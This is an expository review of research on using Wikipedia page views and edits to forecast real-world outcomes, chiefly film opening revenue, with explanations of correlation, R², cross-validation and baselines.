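# Wikipedia page views and edits as early predictors of real-world outcomes

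## What Wikipedia records and what counts as a prediction

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia written by volunteers and hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit. It opened in January 2001 and now has more than 68 million articles in over 300 languages. The Foundation publishes how often people open each article and keeps a public log of every edit. Researchers have used both records to try to forecast things outside Wikipedia, such as a film's opening revenue, a fall in share prices or the result of an election. To be useful for this, the counts have to change before the outcome occurs and add information that a forecaster couldn't already get from a poll, a cinema schedule or yesterday's price.

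The idea of using Wikipedia this way came from work on search engines. In 2009 Ginsberg and colleagues used Google's search logs to estimate the spread of influenza in the United States, and the Google economists Hyunyoung Choi and Hal Varian used search volumes to estimate sales of cars, homes and retail goods. Both studies estimated present conditions, which was useful because official figures come out late, but neither tried to predict future ones. Other researchers tried using Twitter data for films, elections and the stock market. In 2012 Osborne and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to filter the output of a system that looked for breaking stories on Twitter. That November, in *Early Prediction of Movie Box Office Success*, Mestyán, Yasseri and Kertész (2012) tried to forecast opening-weekend revenue from views and edits. In 2013 Moat and colleagues looked for signs of stock market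 moves in Wikipedia data, and Georgescu and colleagues built news timelines from edits. Mestyán and colleagues wrote that moving from "real time monitoring" to "early predicting" remained a big challenge.

### Views and edits

A page view is one successful request for an article. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Page views* defines a successful request as one that gets the response "200 OK", meaning that the server sent the page, or "304 Not Modified", meaning that a saved copy was still current. Saving an edit does not count as a view. The Foundation separately labels requests from programs that identify themselves as bots, along with other traffic that its checks identify as automatic. One person who loads an article ten times adds ten views.

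The Foundation releases these counts as hourly and daily totals. SmartData Collective, a trade site, reproduced some lines from the hourly logs of 2008 and 2009. One begins "en Barack_Obama 997", which gives the language edition, the article and the number of requests in that hour. The line doesn't include readers' names, their locations or the links they followed to the article. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Analytics Datasets*, files using the current definition of a page view begin in May 2015, and an older series goes back to December 2007. The latest figures take about a day, sometimes longer, to appear in the interface behind Wikipedia's public page-view charts.

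An edit is one saved change to an article, and the log stores its time and author. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Analytics Datasets* also include the history of every revision since 2001, with running edit counts for each article and account and a mark on edits that were later undone. Registered editors appear under their account names. People who edited without logging in used to appear under their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. English Wikipedia now gives them a temporary name such as "~2025-01234-78", as Bri, Soni and Oltrepier reported in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (November 2025).

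The Foundation reissues the whole edit history every month, because renaming an account, moving a page or reverting an edit can change records from ten years ago. A researcher who downloads the 2015 history today therefore doesn't get exactly the data a forecaster had in 2015. The difference is probably small for plain edit counts. It matters more for measures that use the label for reverted edits, since nobody could have known at the time which edits would later be reverted.

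Wikipedia gets far more views than edits. *Wikipedia at 25*, a summary for the Pew Research Center (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), puts human page views at an average of about 508 million a day over the past decade. In 2024 there were 5.7 edits a second, nearly 40% of them by bots, which leaves roughly 300,000 human edits a day, or about one for every 1,700 views. Spread evenly over all articles, that would be seven or eight views per article per day and one human edit every seven or eight months. The real distribution is very uneven, and the article on Donald Trump averages just under 45,000 views a day. Even so, views make a usable daily series for any article of moderate interest, while for most articles a daily series of edits is almost all zeros.

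Edits have the advantage of being signed, so a researcher can count how many different people have worked on an article, look at what else they edit and read the words they added. Suppose Anna saves three changes in a row to a film's article, Ben saves one, and Anna saves another. That makes five edits by two editors. Mestyán and colleagues also used a measure called collaborative rigor, which counts consecutive edits by the same person as one, so the total here is three. This stops one person's string of small saves from inflating the count. The team excluded bots from all three measures and used running totals from the article's creation, whereas other studies use the change from one day or week to the next.

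### Leading, coincident and lagging measures

Economists classify statistics by when they change relative to an outcome. Leading indicators change before it, coincident indicators change with it, and lagging indicators change after it. For example, building permits lead the economy, payroll employment coincides with it, and the unemployment rate typically trails an upturn by two or three quarters.

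Lead time is the interval between the moment when someone could make a forecast and the outcome. A restaurant owner who uses Thursday evening's bookings to predict how busy Saturday evening will be has a lead time of two days. Lead time starts only when the data are available. If views of a company's article jump on Thursday and its share price drops on Friday morning, a chart drawn afterwards shows a lead of a day. But Thursday's total may not be published until Friday, too late to forecast the drop.

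A nowcast is an estimate of something that is already happening but has not yet been officially reported. For example, a restaurant owner can look round the room at nine o'clock and guess the evening's takings before closing the till. The flu estimates of 2009 were nowcasts. Nowcasts can be very useful, and they need only a coincident indicator that is available quickly, not a leading one.

Much of the movement in Wikipedia's view and edit counts coincides with events or follows shortly after them. According to Seets and colleagues, the largest one-day total for any article is nearly 15 million views, for the American activist Charlie Kirk on September 10, 2025, the day Kirk was killed. The article had drawn 5.2 million views in total before that day. The article on the London bombings of July 7, 2005 holds the record for edits in one day, with 2,857 in the 24 hours after the attack. The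 pattern is milder for films, where viewers look up an actor or the plot while they are watching, a habit that PPC Land's *Wikipedia's most read articles of 2025 reach 2.4 billion hours* calls the "second screen effect". Views of a film's article can therefore track the size of its audience very closely without helping to predict it before release.

### Why the counts might move early

Page views may rise before an event because people look things up before they act. Someone thinking of seeing a film, voting for a candidate or buying a share may read the article first. Views should then climb across many readers, more steeply as the decision gets closer, and the size of the climb should increase with the number of people about to act. Edits need not change. However, views don't show which way readers will act. A reader of a company's article may be about to buy or sell, and a candidate's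 opponents also visit the candidate's article. This is less of a problem for films, since hardly anyone reads about a film in order to avoid it.

Enthusiasts follow a subject long before the public does. Mestyán and colleagues thought their film data carried an early signal because many Wikipedia editors are committed followers of the film industry who gather information well ahead of a release, whereas tweets increase close to the release date, mostly in response to marketing. Enthusiasts' activity would appear as a slow rise in edits and editor numbers weeks or months ahead, from accounts with a long record in the subject, and page views would rise later. This requires an event named early enough to have an article, which is true of films and elections but not of outbreaks of new diseases.

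Some edits come from insiders who add private information to Wikipedia before it is announced. These edits barely change the totals. There may be only one or a handful, perhaps from a new or temporary account, shortly before the news, while page views stay flat. Finding them requires reading the text of the edits. Insider knowledge is also the explanation most easily confused with coincidence. At the 2024 rate, people make over 100 million edits a year. If one in a million happens to guess or invent something that then comes true, about a hundred edits a year will appear to come from insiders when none were involved.

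An advertising campaign sends people to both a film's Wikipedia article and the cinema, so page views could rise before a release even if nobody decided to see the film by reading Wikipedia. Page views can still be useful for forecasting, because a predictor doesn't have to cause the outcome. But how useful they are depends on what the forecaster already knows. A studio knows its own advertising budget and may learn little from page views that respond to it.

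### How researchers test a forecast

The simplest check is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. For each film in a set, write down the views x up to some day before release, and the revenue y. Then

r = (mean of xy − mean of x × mean of y) / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

where the standard deviation measures how widely the values spread around their mean. The result is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and close to 0 when there is no straight-line relation. Extreme cases have a lot of pull on it. Nine small films with no relation at all between views and revenue, plus one blockbuster with a hundred times as much of both, give an r close to 1.

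To forecast revenue, researchers fit a regression, which is a formula such as revenue = a × views + b, with a and b chosen to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. R² is the share of the variation in revenue that the formula accounts for. Suppose three films earn $10 million, $20 million and $30 million, and the forecasts are $12 million, $18 million and $30 million. The squared errors add up to 4 + 4 + 0 = 8, and the squared distances from the average of 20 add up to 100 + 0 + 100 = 200. R² is therefore 1 − 8/200, or 0.96. When a fitted formula has only one input, its R² on the same data is r squared, so with an r of 0.5 the formula accounts for a quarter of the variation.

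By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if a relation at least that strong would appear less than 5% of the time when no real relation exists. With 400 cases, an r of 0.1 is significant even though it accounts for only 1% of the variation. The English Wikipedia alone has about 7 million articles, and if none of them were related to the stock market, about 350,000 would still pass a 5% test. Trying many signals on the same data and reporting the ones that happened to work is called data snooping, and it can be unintentional.

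A formula can also fit the quirks of the particular cases used to build it. Cross-validation guards against that. In the ten-fold version, which Mestyán and colleagues used, researchers split their films at random into ten groups, fit the formula on nine of them and test it on the tenth. They repeat this until every group has been tested, then average the ten scores. This is a real test but a fairly mild one, because the random split ignores release dates. If all the films came out in 2010, data from a December film can help to forecast a March film, even though those data did not exist in March.

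A stricter out-of-sample test uses cases that played no part in building the formula, ideally from a later period. A signal can pass a test that splits the cases at random and still fail the following year, because readers' habits or Wikipedia's traffic has changed. A forecast published before the event is a stricter test still, because nobody can adjust it afterwards.

Even a forecast that passes all of these tests may not need Wikipedia. The baseline is the forecast that someone could make without it, and the gain over the baseline is what Wikipedia contributes. Imagine a study of film openings with these results:

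| Forecast uses | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Number of cinemas showing the film | 0.80 |
| Number of cinemas and page views | 0.80 |

Page views alone might score 0.75 in the same study, and researchers could truthfully report that Wikipedia accounts for three quarters of the variation in revenue. But page views would add nothing to a forecast that already used the cinema listings. Sometimes the baseline is just a calendar. Seets and colleagues point out that views of Mariah Carey's article jump every December, but a calendar already shows when Christmas is coming.

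Comparing a signal with the obvious forecast can also show that a tiny R² is useful. The obvious forecast of tomorrow's share price is today's price, which accounts for none of the change between the two. A signal that accounted for even 1% of that change, and kept doing so in new data, could be worth a good deal of money if trading costs did not cancel the gains.

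## Film releases: which counts track opening revenue, and how the link tightens before release

Films are a convenient test because studios announce release dates well ahead, a film's Wikipedia article often exists long before release, and opening-weekend revenue is one clear figure to forecast. Mestyán and colleagues looked at films shown in US cinemas in 2010. Box Office Mojo, which records cinema takings, listed 535 of them, with each film's opening-weekend revenue and theater count.

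### Matching films to articles

The team compared the Box Office Mojo titles with article titles in two Wikipedia categories, "2009 films" and "2010 films". It needed the earlier category because some films had opened abroad in 2009 before reaching the United States. It also removed punctuation and the suffixes that Wikipedia adds to distinguish articles with the same name, as in "Avatar (2009 film)" and "Avatar (computing)".

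This matched 312 films, or 58%. Films with different titles on the two sites would have dropped out, as would films that first opened abroad in 2008. Small and foreign films probably dropped out more often than large ones, so the results probably describe the year's better-known releases. Once a film is matched, though, it is clear which film people are reading about. Tweets and searches are harder to sort, because someone who types "Frozen" may not mean the film.

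Mestyán and colleagues measured time in days from each film's US release, so day −30 is thirty days before it opened. Every measure is a running total up to a given day.

Public logs of page views start in December 2007 and the data for July 2008 are corrupt, so the team counted views from 500 days before each film's release. For a film that opened on January 1, 2010, the count starts on August 19, 2008, shortly after the corrupt data end.

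The logs also record each view under the title the reader requested, and articles on unfinished films often change title. Suppose an article draws 4,000 views as "Untitled heist film", then moves to the film's final name and draws 20,000 more. Counting only views under the final name would miss a sixth of the total, all of them early. The team traced title changes through each article's history and merged the counts.

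The old logs also include requests for pages that did not exist. The team kept these requests as a sign of early interest, so a film's views can start before the first edit to its article. A researcher who repeats the work with today's page-view files loses this part of the signal, because the current definition counts only pages that the server delivered.

### Four measures of activity and one of supply

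Mestyán and colleagues built four activity measures from these records: views (V), number of editors (U), edits (E) and collaborative rigor (R), which counts several edits in a row by the same person as one.

The term "rigor" comes from research on how Wikipedia editors work together, but its meaning has shifted. In the original study, by Royce Kimmons of the University of Texas, rigor is the number of revisions, according to the abstract reproduced by Price (2011) in *New Research Article*. The film version (R) counts runs of edits instead. It is never lower than the number of editors (U) or higher than the number of edits (E), because each editor starts at least one run and each run contains at least one edit. If two people take turns and save three changes each, the article gains six edits and six points of rigor, but only two editors. Rigor therefore grows fastest when people respond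 to one another, whether they are cooperating or arguing.

The team's fifth measure, the number of theaters showing the film on its first weekend, comes from outside Wikipedia. It measures supply, which limits revenue because a film on thirty screens can't earn much however many people want to see it. Each film has a single theater count, with no history. De Silva and Compton (2014), in *Prediction of Foreign Box Office Revenues Based on Wikipedia Page Activity*, noted that screen counts are often available before a release. Presumably they are not available a year before, when the Wikipedia totals have already begun to grow.

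### How the correlation changes over time

Mestyán and colleagues calculated Pearson's r between each activity measure and opening revenue across all 312 films, and repeated the calculation for each day. The correlation for day t, r(t), uses each film's running total up to that day. Revenue is the same in every calculation, so a rise in r(t) means that the films' totals have moved closer to a straight-line relation with opening revenue.

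All four correlations rise gradually as release approaches, then sharply around the release day. Before release, page views have the highest correlation of the four, and a regression on views alone forecasts revenue about as well as one on the number of theaters alone.

Views probably predict better than the editing measures partly because there are so many more of them. At Wikipedia's average of about 1,700 views per human edit, a film with 50,000 early views would have about 30 edits, so one keen editor could move it a long way up the ranking. A single act of vandalism and its repair by someone else would add two edits and perhaps two editors. Readers are also much closer than editors to a sample of the future audience. The gap in predictive value is wider still in finance, where Moat and colleagues found a signal in page views and none in edits.

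The team also tested the article's age at the film's release and the article's length, but neither correlated significantly with revenue. With 312 films, a correlation of about 0.11 would be significant at the 5% level, so age and length can each account for at most about 1% of the variation in this sample.

The team plotted daily activity for two films, *The Wolfman*, which opened at $31.5 million, and *MacGruber*, which opened at $4.0 million. *The Wolfman* had more daily views and new editors. For both films, the daily figures rose towards release and then fell, so the days around release added far more to the running totals than the months before.

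An invented example shows what this does to the correlation. Four films open at $5 million, $10 million, $30 million and $75 million.

| Invented film | Opening revenue ($ million) | Views up to a month before (thousands) | Views up to the day before (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 60 | 80 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| C | 30 | 50 | 150 |
| D | 75 | 70 | 300 |

The correlation between views and revenue rises from 0.60 a month before release to 0.99 the day before. For the earlier date, the mean of views times revenue is 1,812.5 and the product of the two means is 50 × 30 = 1,500, so the covariance is 312.5. The standard deviations are 18.7 for views and 27.6 for revenue, and their product is about 517. The correlation is the covariance divided by that product, or 312.5 / 517. The same calculation for the day before release is 2,525 / 2,538.

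Most of the change comes from film A, which has the second-highest view total a month before release but the lowest revenue. It might be the latest in a series with a small, devoted following whose members had all read the article by the spring. In the last month it gains only 20,000 views, while D gains 230,000. A's early views still count toward its total, but the other films' later views outweigh them.

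In the example, the early correlation also depends almost entirely on one large film. Without film D, the correlation a month before release drops from 0.60 to 0.09, while the one on the day before drops only to 0.95. Real samples are much larger, but film revenues are very uneven, and the regression of Mestyán and colleagues was most precise for popular films and poor for small ones.

MIT Technology Review's *Now Wikipedia Used to Predict Movie Box Office Revenues* linked this weakness to the distribution of opening revenues in the sample, which has two peaks, with one group of films earning a lot, another earning modestly, and few in between. None of the Wikipedia measures has two peaks. If revenue were proportional to views, the two distributions would have the same shape, so something other than public interest must be separating the groups. Supply is a good candidate, since two films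 with similar readership can open on 3,000 screens and on 30. Mestyán and colleagues cite earlier work by Pan and Sinha, who found that the number of theaters showing a film also has two peaks.

### Why the link tightens

The link tightens partly because there is more data closer to release. If a film can expect 100 views over some period, chance will typically move the count by about 10, or 10%. With 10,000 views, chance moves it by about 1%. This matters for obscure films and for edits, which are scarce. It can't explain much for a film that already has tens of thousands of views one month before release. Film A's early total was misleading because its early readers were not typical of ticket buyers, not because of chance.

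The mix of readers changes as people start to make plans. Google (2013) reported that 48% of moviegoers choose their film on the day they buy the ticket, and that searches for films increase in the weeks close to release. Google's post encouraged studios to buy search advertising, so its figures deserve some caution, but late decisions are plausible. De Silva and Compton suggested that views of a film's Wikipedia article may stand in for searches about the film, because the article is usually among the top search results. If so, the running total of views gains more likely ticket buyers in the final weeks. It still leaves out many buyers, since Thursday's count can't include someone who decides on Saturday afternoon.

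Advertising follows a similar timetable. *The effectiveness of pre-release advertising for motion pictures* (Elberse and Anand, 2007) reports that major studios spent an average of over $36 million advertising each film in 2005, about 90% of it before release. *Prelaunch Advertising for Movies* (2025), which covers 1,276 US films from January 2009 to July 2012, including the year of the Wikipedia sample, puts the pre-release share at 80–90% for most studios. If campaigns send people to a film's Wikipedia article, films with bigger campaigns will pull ahead in views shortly before they pull ahead in revenue.

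The evidence that advertising drives the pre-release rise in Wikipedia views is weaker than one might expect. UNSW BusinessThink's *How pre-release consumer buzz drives box office performance* describes a study of 330 films from 2016 and 2017 that tracked posts on X, Google searches and activity around YouTube trailers daily for the eight weeks before release. Mass-media advertising had no significant effect on any of these measures, although it did raise ticket sales directly. Studios' own social media posts had much more effect, and trailers helped too. The study did not measure Wikipedia views, but if views follow searches, television campaigns may contribute less to the rise than their timing suggests. Advertising and views could also move together because, as Elberse and Anand describe, studios spend more on advertising films they already expect to be popular.

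The same study found that pre-release activity reinforces itself. Posts about a film lead other people to search for it, and a day of heavy posting leads to more posting the next day. Such a process widens the gaps between films as release approaches, so two films with similar early totals, like A and D in the example, can end up far apart. Views then rise because the excitement has spread to people who had never heard of the film a month earlier.

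Earlier data sometimes forecasts a film's opening revenue better than later data. Google studied 99 of the top hits of 2012 and found that searches for trailers four weeks before release had the strongest link to opening revenue, even though more people searched later. According to Celluloid Junkie's *Dissecting Google's Box Office Prediction Study* (2013), a model that used those searches was 2% more accurate than Google's models based on later data. The model also used the season and whether the film belonged to a franchise, so its accuracy doesn't come from the searches alone. The result may not hold for flops, because the study covered only hits. Someone who looks for a trailer a month ahead probably has a more definite interest in the film than someone who looks it up because it is suddenly getting a lot of publicity, and running totals of Wikipedia views count both.

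De Silva and Compton repeated the exercise on 325 films that opened in the United States in 2013, and on films from four other countries. They ran a separate regression for each day, with the number of screens and the running total of views as inputs. The number of screens stays the same from day to day, so any change in fit comes from the views. The fit improved towards release in the United States, Australia and Germany, but not in Japan. In Britain the fit was best 50 days before release, then worsened until a slight recovery in the last few days.

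Their explanation for Britain is that readers in all English-speaking countries use the same Wikipedia. If a film opens in New York three weeks before London, American cinemagoers visit the article first, and the total up to the British release partly reflects the American one. More than 90 films on the British list had a different release date in the United States. But the same was true of the Australian list, where the usual rise still appeared, so shared readership can't be the whole answer. The rise was also missing in Japan, even though Japanese readers have their own Wikipedia. The rise towards release appears in the American market and in some other countries, but not in all of them.

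### The jump at release

Only part of the jump in the correlations around release is useful to a forecaster. Views on the days just before a film opens come from people deciding whether to go. Once the film is showing, many views come from people who have already seen it, so higher revenue leads to more views.

This effect is strong enough to produce a high correlation by itself. If nobody looks at the articles for the four invented films during the last month before release, the totals stay at 60, 20, 50 and 70 thousand and r stays at 0.60. The films then open, and for every $1 million in ticket sales, 2,000 people look up the film afterwards (roughly one cinemagoer in sixty, at about $8 a ticket). The totals become 70, 40, 110 and 220 thousand, and r rises to 0.98 even though views before release have not changed.

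For a typical opening, page views stop being purely predictive sometime on Friday, because that day's total includes people who have already been to the first screenings. Daily totals are published a day late, so a forecast made before the first screening can use views only up to Wednesday or, at best, Thursday. Views peak after the weekend has begun, and that peak measures how many people went to see the film.

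### Did committed editors supply the early signal?

Mestyán and colleagues attributed Wikipedia's early signal to editors who follow film closely. If that is right, edits should be the most informative measure early on. In their results, though, views have the highest correlation with opening revenue throughout the period before release, and views come mostly from people who never edit.

Another difficulty is that neither the age nor the length of an article tracks revenue. If enthusiasts could spot promising films early, they would start those articles sooner and make them longer. Committed editors probably follow the industry closely, but they may be just as thorough about films that hardly anyone will see. The Kimmons abstract gives some support to that reading, since most of the 1,271 randomly chosen articles, which had 85,563 revisions in total, were the work of relatively few contributors.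 A small group that gives every film the same attention would produce similar editing totals for hits and flops, so those totals would not help a forecaster tell them apart.

Expert editors may also be following the public. Gorbatâi (2012), in *Social Structure and Mechanisms of Collective Production*, used records of edits and views on the English Wikipedia and concluded that expert editors learn from ordinary readers' edits which articles are in demand. If so, a burst of expert work on a film's article would be a response to interest that had already shown up in its page views.

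The team's claim that Twitter activity, unlike Wikipedia activity, came too late to help is also less well supported than it seems. The team compared its work with a Twitter study by Asur and Huberman, which made its forecasts the night before release and so didn't test whether tweets a month earlier would have worked. The later study of 330 films looked at posts over the eight weeks before release and found that they had more influence on opening revenue than searches or trailer activity. A 10% increase in posts was associated with about 2.3% more revenue. Twitter changed a lot between 2010 and 2016, so this doesn't prove that early tweets were informative in the year of the Wikipedia sample.

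Enthusiasts may still matter indirectly, by creating an article early enough for other people to find it. The edit log records who made each edit, so a researcher could test the stronger claim directly. The researcher would count only the accounts that had already worked on, say, fifty film articles, and check whether their activity 100 days before release tracks revenue better than views do. Mestyán and colleagues counted all human editors alike, whatever their experience with film articles.

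## Film releases: how accurate the forecasts were and what they added

A studio deciding how many screens to book or how much to spend on advertising needs a forecast in dollars, which a correlation doesn't give. Mestyán and colleagues produced one with a linear regression that can take several inputs at once:

revenue = a₁(t) × x₁(t) + a₂(t) × x₂(t) + … + C(t)

Each x is an input, such as a film's running total of views on day t, and has its own weight a. The team fitted a new formula for each day because the totals keep growing, which makes one day's weights wrong for the next.

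For the four invented films in the previous section, the best formula using only views is $893 per view minus $14.6 million a month before release, and $299 per view minus $14.8 million the day before. The amounts per view are large because most ticket buyers never open the article. Film A took $5 million, but its forecast is $38.9 million with the first formula and $9.1 million with the second.

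Mestyán and colleagues tried several combinations of their four Wikipedia counts (views, editors, edits and rigor) and the number of theaters. They scored each combination by ten-fold cross-validation, each time fitting the weights on about 281 films and forecasting the other 31 or so. The combination of all five inputs did best, with an average R² of 0.77 about a month before release.

The benchmark for ordinary industry forecasts was the number of theaters alone, which scored 0.57, according to Discover's *Wikipedia Predicts How Movies Will Perform at the Box Office*. Views alone did roughly as well. Adding either views or the number of editors to the theater count raised the score well above 0.57. Views and theater counts must therefore carry partly different information, presumably about demand and supply.

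Discover described the result as "77 percent accuracy", which makes it sound better than it is. R² is based on squared errors, so the typical error is the square root of (1 − R²) times the standard deviation of revenue, or about 0.66 standard deviations with theaters alone and 0.48 with all five inputs. Wikipedia data cut the typical error by roughly a quarter, a real gain, but left it at about half the spread between films.

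### When forecasters learn the theater count

The five-input formula uses the number of theaters on the opening weekend at every date, including a month before release, when nobody has that number yet. *Theater Counts (Updated)* (2017), from the film-revenue site The Numbers, shows the usual timetable. On Thursday, July 13, 2017, the site listed *War for the Planet of the Apes* at 4,022 theaters for the next day. It had only estimates for the following weekend, such as 3,600 for *Dunkirk*, and the studio behind *Valerian and the City of a Thousand Planets* didn't supply an estimate until that Friday. The timetable had hardly changed by 2025, when The Numbers' *Theater Counts News Articles* (2025) gave the count for *Wicked: For Good* on November 20, the day before it opened.

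A forecaster gets an estimate about a week ahead and the final figure the day before, so nobody could have made, a month ahead, the exact forecast that had an R² of 0.77.

Using the final theater count may have inflated the model's accuracy only modestly. Whether a film opens on 3,000 screens or 30 probably matters most, and a studio decides that early, so a rough figure from the release plan might work nearly as well as the final one. But cinemas can add screens for a film that attracts attention in the last weeks before release, and then the final count contains late information about demand. Rerunning the model with only the counts available on each date would show how much this matters. Until then, the score for views alone, roughly 0.57, is a safer guide to how well Wikipedia data could forecast without the theater count.

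The baseline also changes a month before release, when a forecaster has no theater count but still knows the film's budget and whether it is a sequel. *From Data to Dollars* (2025), a study from Texas Christian University, tested 19 variables on the 1,000 largest opening weekends and found that only theater count, sequel status and budget were significant. Sequels and expensive films presumably attract more readers. Mestyán and colleagues used neither sequel status nor budget, so some of the gain they credited to Wikipedia may come from facts that every studio already has.

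The theater count also seems fairly easy to improve on. The review *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017) describes a study of total box-office revenue in which the theater count alone had an R² of 0.68. Adding features of the films' social media fan pages raised it to 0.88, the same gain of 0.20, from a different measure of public interest.

### The comparison with Twitter

Mestyán and colleagues also tested their model against the best-known forecast from social media. In *Predicting the Future With Social Media*, Asur and Huberman (2010) collected 2.89 million tweets about 24 films that opened widely in the United States between November 2009 and February 2010. They left out films such as *2012*, whose titles made relevant tweets hard to identify. Their main measure was the number of tweets per hour in the week before release. They compared it with prices on the Hollywood Stock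 Exchange, an online game in which players trade shares in films with play money. They called these prices the industry's gold standard for forecasts.

| Inputs | Adjusted R² for opening revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Average tweets per hour over the week | 0.80 |
| Tweets per hour on each of the seven days | 0.93 |
| The seven daily rates and the theater count | 0.973 |
| Hollywood Stock Exchange prices and the theater count | 0.965 |

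Adjusted R² includes a deduction for each input, because adding any input, even random numbers, improves the fit to the films used to build the formula. Without the deduction, the Twitter model's 0.973 becomes about 0.98, the figure Mestyán and colleagues quote.

When they fitted their model to the same 24 films, its R² was above 0.925 a month before release and reached 0.94 a few days before. They conceded that Twitter was slightly more accurate on the eve of release, but argued that Wikipedia gave nearly the same accuracy much earlier and didn't require analyzing what people wrote.

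Both teams tested their formulas on the same 24 films they had used to fit them. The Twitter model had nine adjustable numbers, one for each of its eight inputs plus a constant. On a sample that small, eight columns of random numbers would give an average R² of about 0.35, and five columns, the number of inputs in the Wikipedia model, would give about 0.22. The Wikipedia model scored 0.77 on films not used to fit it. Part of the difference between that and its 0.94 on the 24 films comes from testing on the films used for fitting. The rest is probably due to the sample, since 24 wide releases with distinctive titles are easier to forecast than 312 films of every size.

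The month of extra lead time is also less certain than it looks, because the Wikipedia model still used the final theater count and the Twitter model it was compared with used only tweets from the last week before release. The Hollywood Stock Exchange, which Mestyán and colleagues did not compare with their model, would have been a better benchmark. On these 24 films, a model using its prices and the theater count has an unadjusted R² of about 0.98, against 0.94 for the Wikipedia model. Players can trade a film's shares well before it opens, so the exchange's prices also provide early forecasts.

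### Blockbusters and small films

R² calculated in dollars depends heavily on a few very large films. Among the 24 films, *Twilight: New Moon* opened at $142 million and *Avatar* at $77 million, while *Transylmania* opened at $263,941. If every film except the top two had opened at $15 million, the average for all 24 would be about $23 million. A formula that forecast *New Moon* and *Avatar* exactly, and $23 million for every other film, would then be more than 50% too high on 22 of the 24 films. Its R² would still be 0.93, about the same as the Wikipedia model's a month before release. The real openings varied more, so such a formula would have a lower R² on them, but two films would still account for most of it.

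In the full sample, the model's forecasts from 30 days before release were close for *Iron Man 2*, *Toy Story 3*, *Inception* and *Shutter Island*, but poor for *Never Let Me Go*, *Animal Kingdom* and *The Killer Inside Me*. The model forecast negative revenue for some very small films. In the invented example, the formula for the day before release subtracts $14.8 million for every film, so a film with 40,000 views gets a forecast of −$2.9 million.

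Mestyán and colleagues attributed the poor forecasts for small films to a lack of data, since these films have fewer views and edits. That is probably part of the reason, but the method would allow large percentage errors on small films even if their counts were perfect. A $3 million error on a film that earned $300,000 adds exactly as much to the sum of squares as a $3 million error on *Inception*.

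The usual remedy is to fit the logarithm of revenue. An error by a factor of two then counts equally for small and large films, and forecast revenue can't be negative. The team fitted the model in dollars but drew its chart of forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where the negative ones could not appear.

By contrast, when De Silva and Compton removed the 100 highest-grossing films from their American sample, their best R² rose from about 0.61 to almost 0.72. They suggested that the success of lesser-known films might be easier to predict. The result at least shows that the signal doesn't come only from blockbusters. However, R² compares the errors with the variation among the films that remain, and without the top 100 an error of a few million dollars may be large next to a typical opening. Small films may therefore be easier or harder to predict, depending on whether the forecaster cares about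 errors in dollars or in percentages.

### Other years and other countries

The cross-validation used only films from 2010, so it did not test whether the formula would work in 2011. If readership of film articles grew by a third while cinema audiences stayed the same, a formula based on views would forecast far too much revenue for nearly every film.

De Silva and Compton come closest to a test on a later year, with films from 2013. Their lead times ranged from weeks to one day before release. But they estimated new weights from the 2013 films instead of applying the 2010 formula, so they tested whether the method still worked, not whether the old weights did. The table shows the best fit in each country for their formulas, which used only views and screens.

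| Market | Films | Release years | Highest R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 325 | 2013 | 0.61 |
| Australia | 118 | 2013–14 | 0.57 |
| Germany | 105 | 2013 | 0.45 |
| Britain | 141 | 2013–14 | 0.34 |
| Japan | 95 | 2013 | 0.30 |

They considered the American and Australian forecasts reasonably accurate, but the other three too inaccurate to be useful. In Japan the formula often forecast twice what a film earned. Mestyán and colleagues had expected the method to carry over easily to other languages and local markets because it doesn't depend on analyzing text.

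Screen counts also predicted opening revenue poorly in Germany, Britain and Japan, so the weak forecasts there can't be explained entirely by De Silva and Compton's suggestion that people in those countries may not use Wikipedia to choose a film. De Silva and Compton appear to have calculated R² on the same films they used to fit the model. If so, adding page views could not have lowered it, and screens alone accounted for at most 34% of the variation in Britain and 30% in Japan, compared with 57% for theaters alone in the 2010 American sample.

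De Silva and Compton did not report a score for screen counts alone, so their study can't show how much Wikipedia added in any country. They describe the screen count as the number of screens a film played on while in theaters. If that means the film's widest release, some of the counts include information from after the opening. *The Big Sick*, for example, went from 326 theaters to 2,597 in July 2017 because its limited release had gone well.

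They did use a stricter check for individual films. They left out one film at a time, fitted the formula to the others using page views up to seven days before release, and measured the error for the omitted film as a share of its actual revenue. In the United States these errors were reasonably small, but the chart covers only the 50 highest-grossing films.

### Whether online data beats ordinary forecasts

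Researchers at Yahoo had already compared online data with ordinary baselines, using search volume instead of Wikipedia views. They forecast the opening-weekend revenue of films, the first-month sales of video games and the positions of songs on the Billboard Hot 100, typically days to weeks ahead. *What Can Search Predict?* (Goel, 2009) summarized the study, which Goel and four colleagues published in 2010.

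Search volume predicted all three outcomes, but models built from ordinary public data often did better, and combining the two generally improved forecasts only modestly. Goel used the weather in Cold Bay, Alaska, to show why an impressive score needs a baseline. Forecasting clouds there every day is 97% accurate because the town has only about ten sunny days a year. Goel thought search data would be most useful where good baselines are hard to build, because it is cheap, immediate and covers almost any subject.

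Even the modest improvements may be overstated. *Forecasting demand with internet searches and (social media shares)* (Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes, 2016) lists the Yahoo study among those with no out-of-sample test, and gains measured without such a test usually shrink on new cases.

Google's study of trailer searches has the same problem. Search volume alone accounted for 70% of the variation in revenue, according to Celluloid Junkie. The better-known figure, 94% accuracy four weeks before release, came from a model that also used season and franchise status, Fox News (2015) reported. Without a score for season and franchise status alone, we can't tell how much the searches added.

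Television is a harder test for Wikipedia data than film, because a series' past ratings already help forecast its future ones. In *A Structured Analysis of Unstructured Big Data by Leveraging Cloud Computing*, Liu, Singh and Srinivasan (2016) tried to forecast the ratings of 30 American series and prime-time football games using five years of tweets, Google searches, Wikipedia page views, reviews and news articles. Past ratings were better predictors than the volume of any of these. Wikipedia views were among the "very weak predictors", because people typically look up a show after it has aired. Only a detailed analysis of what people wrote in their tweets, such as plans to watch that night, did better than past ratings.

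A new film has no ratings from the previous week, so early interest can add more to a forecast. Video games show the same difference before and after release. Goel's team found that searches predicted a game's first-month sales. In *Evaluating the Use of Internet Search Volumes for Time Series Modeling*, Ruohonen and Hyrynsalmi followed weekly sales and searches for nearly a hundred games after launch. For only a few games did one week's searches improve a forecast of the next week's sales based on past sales. Searches and sales mostly rose and fell in the same week.

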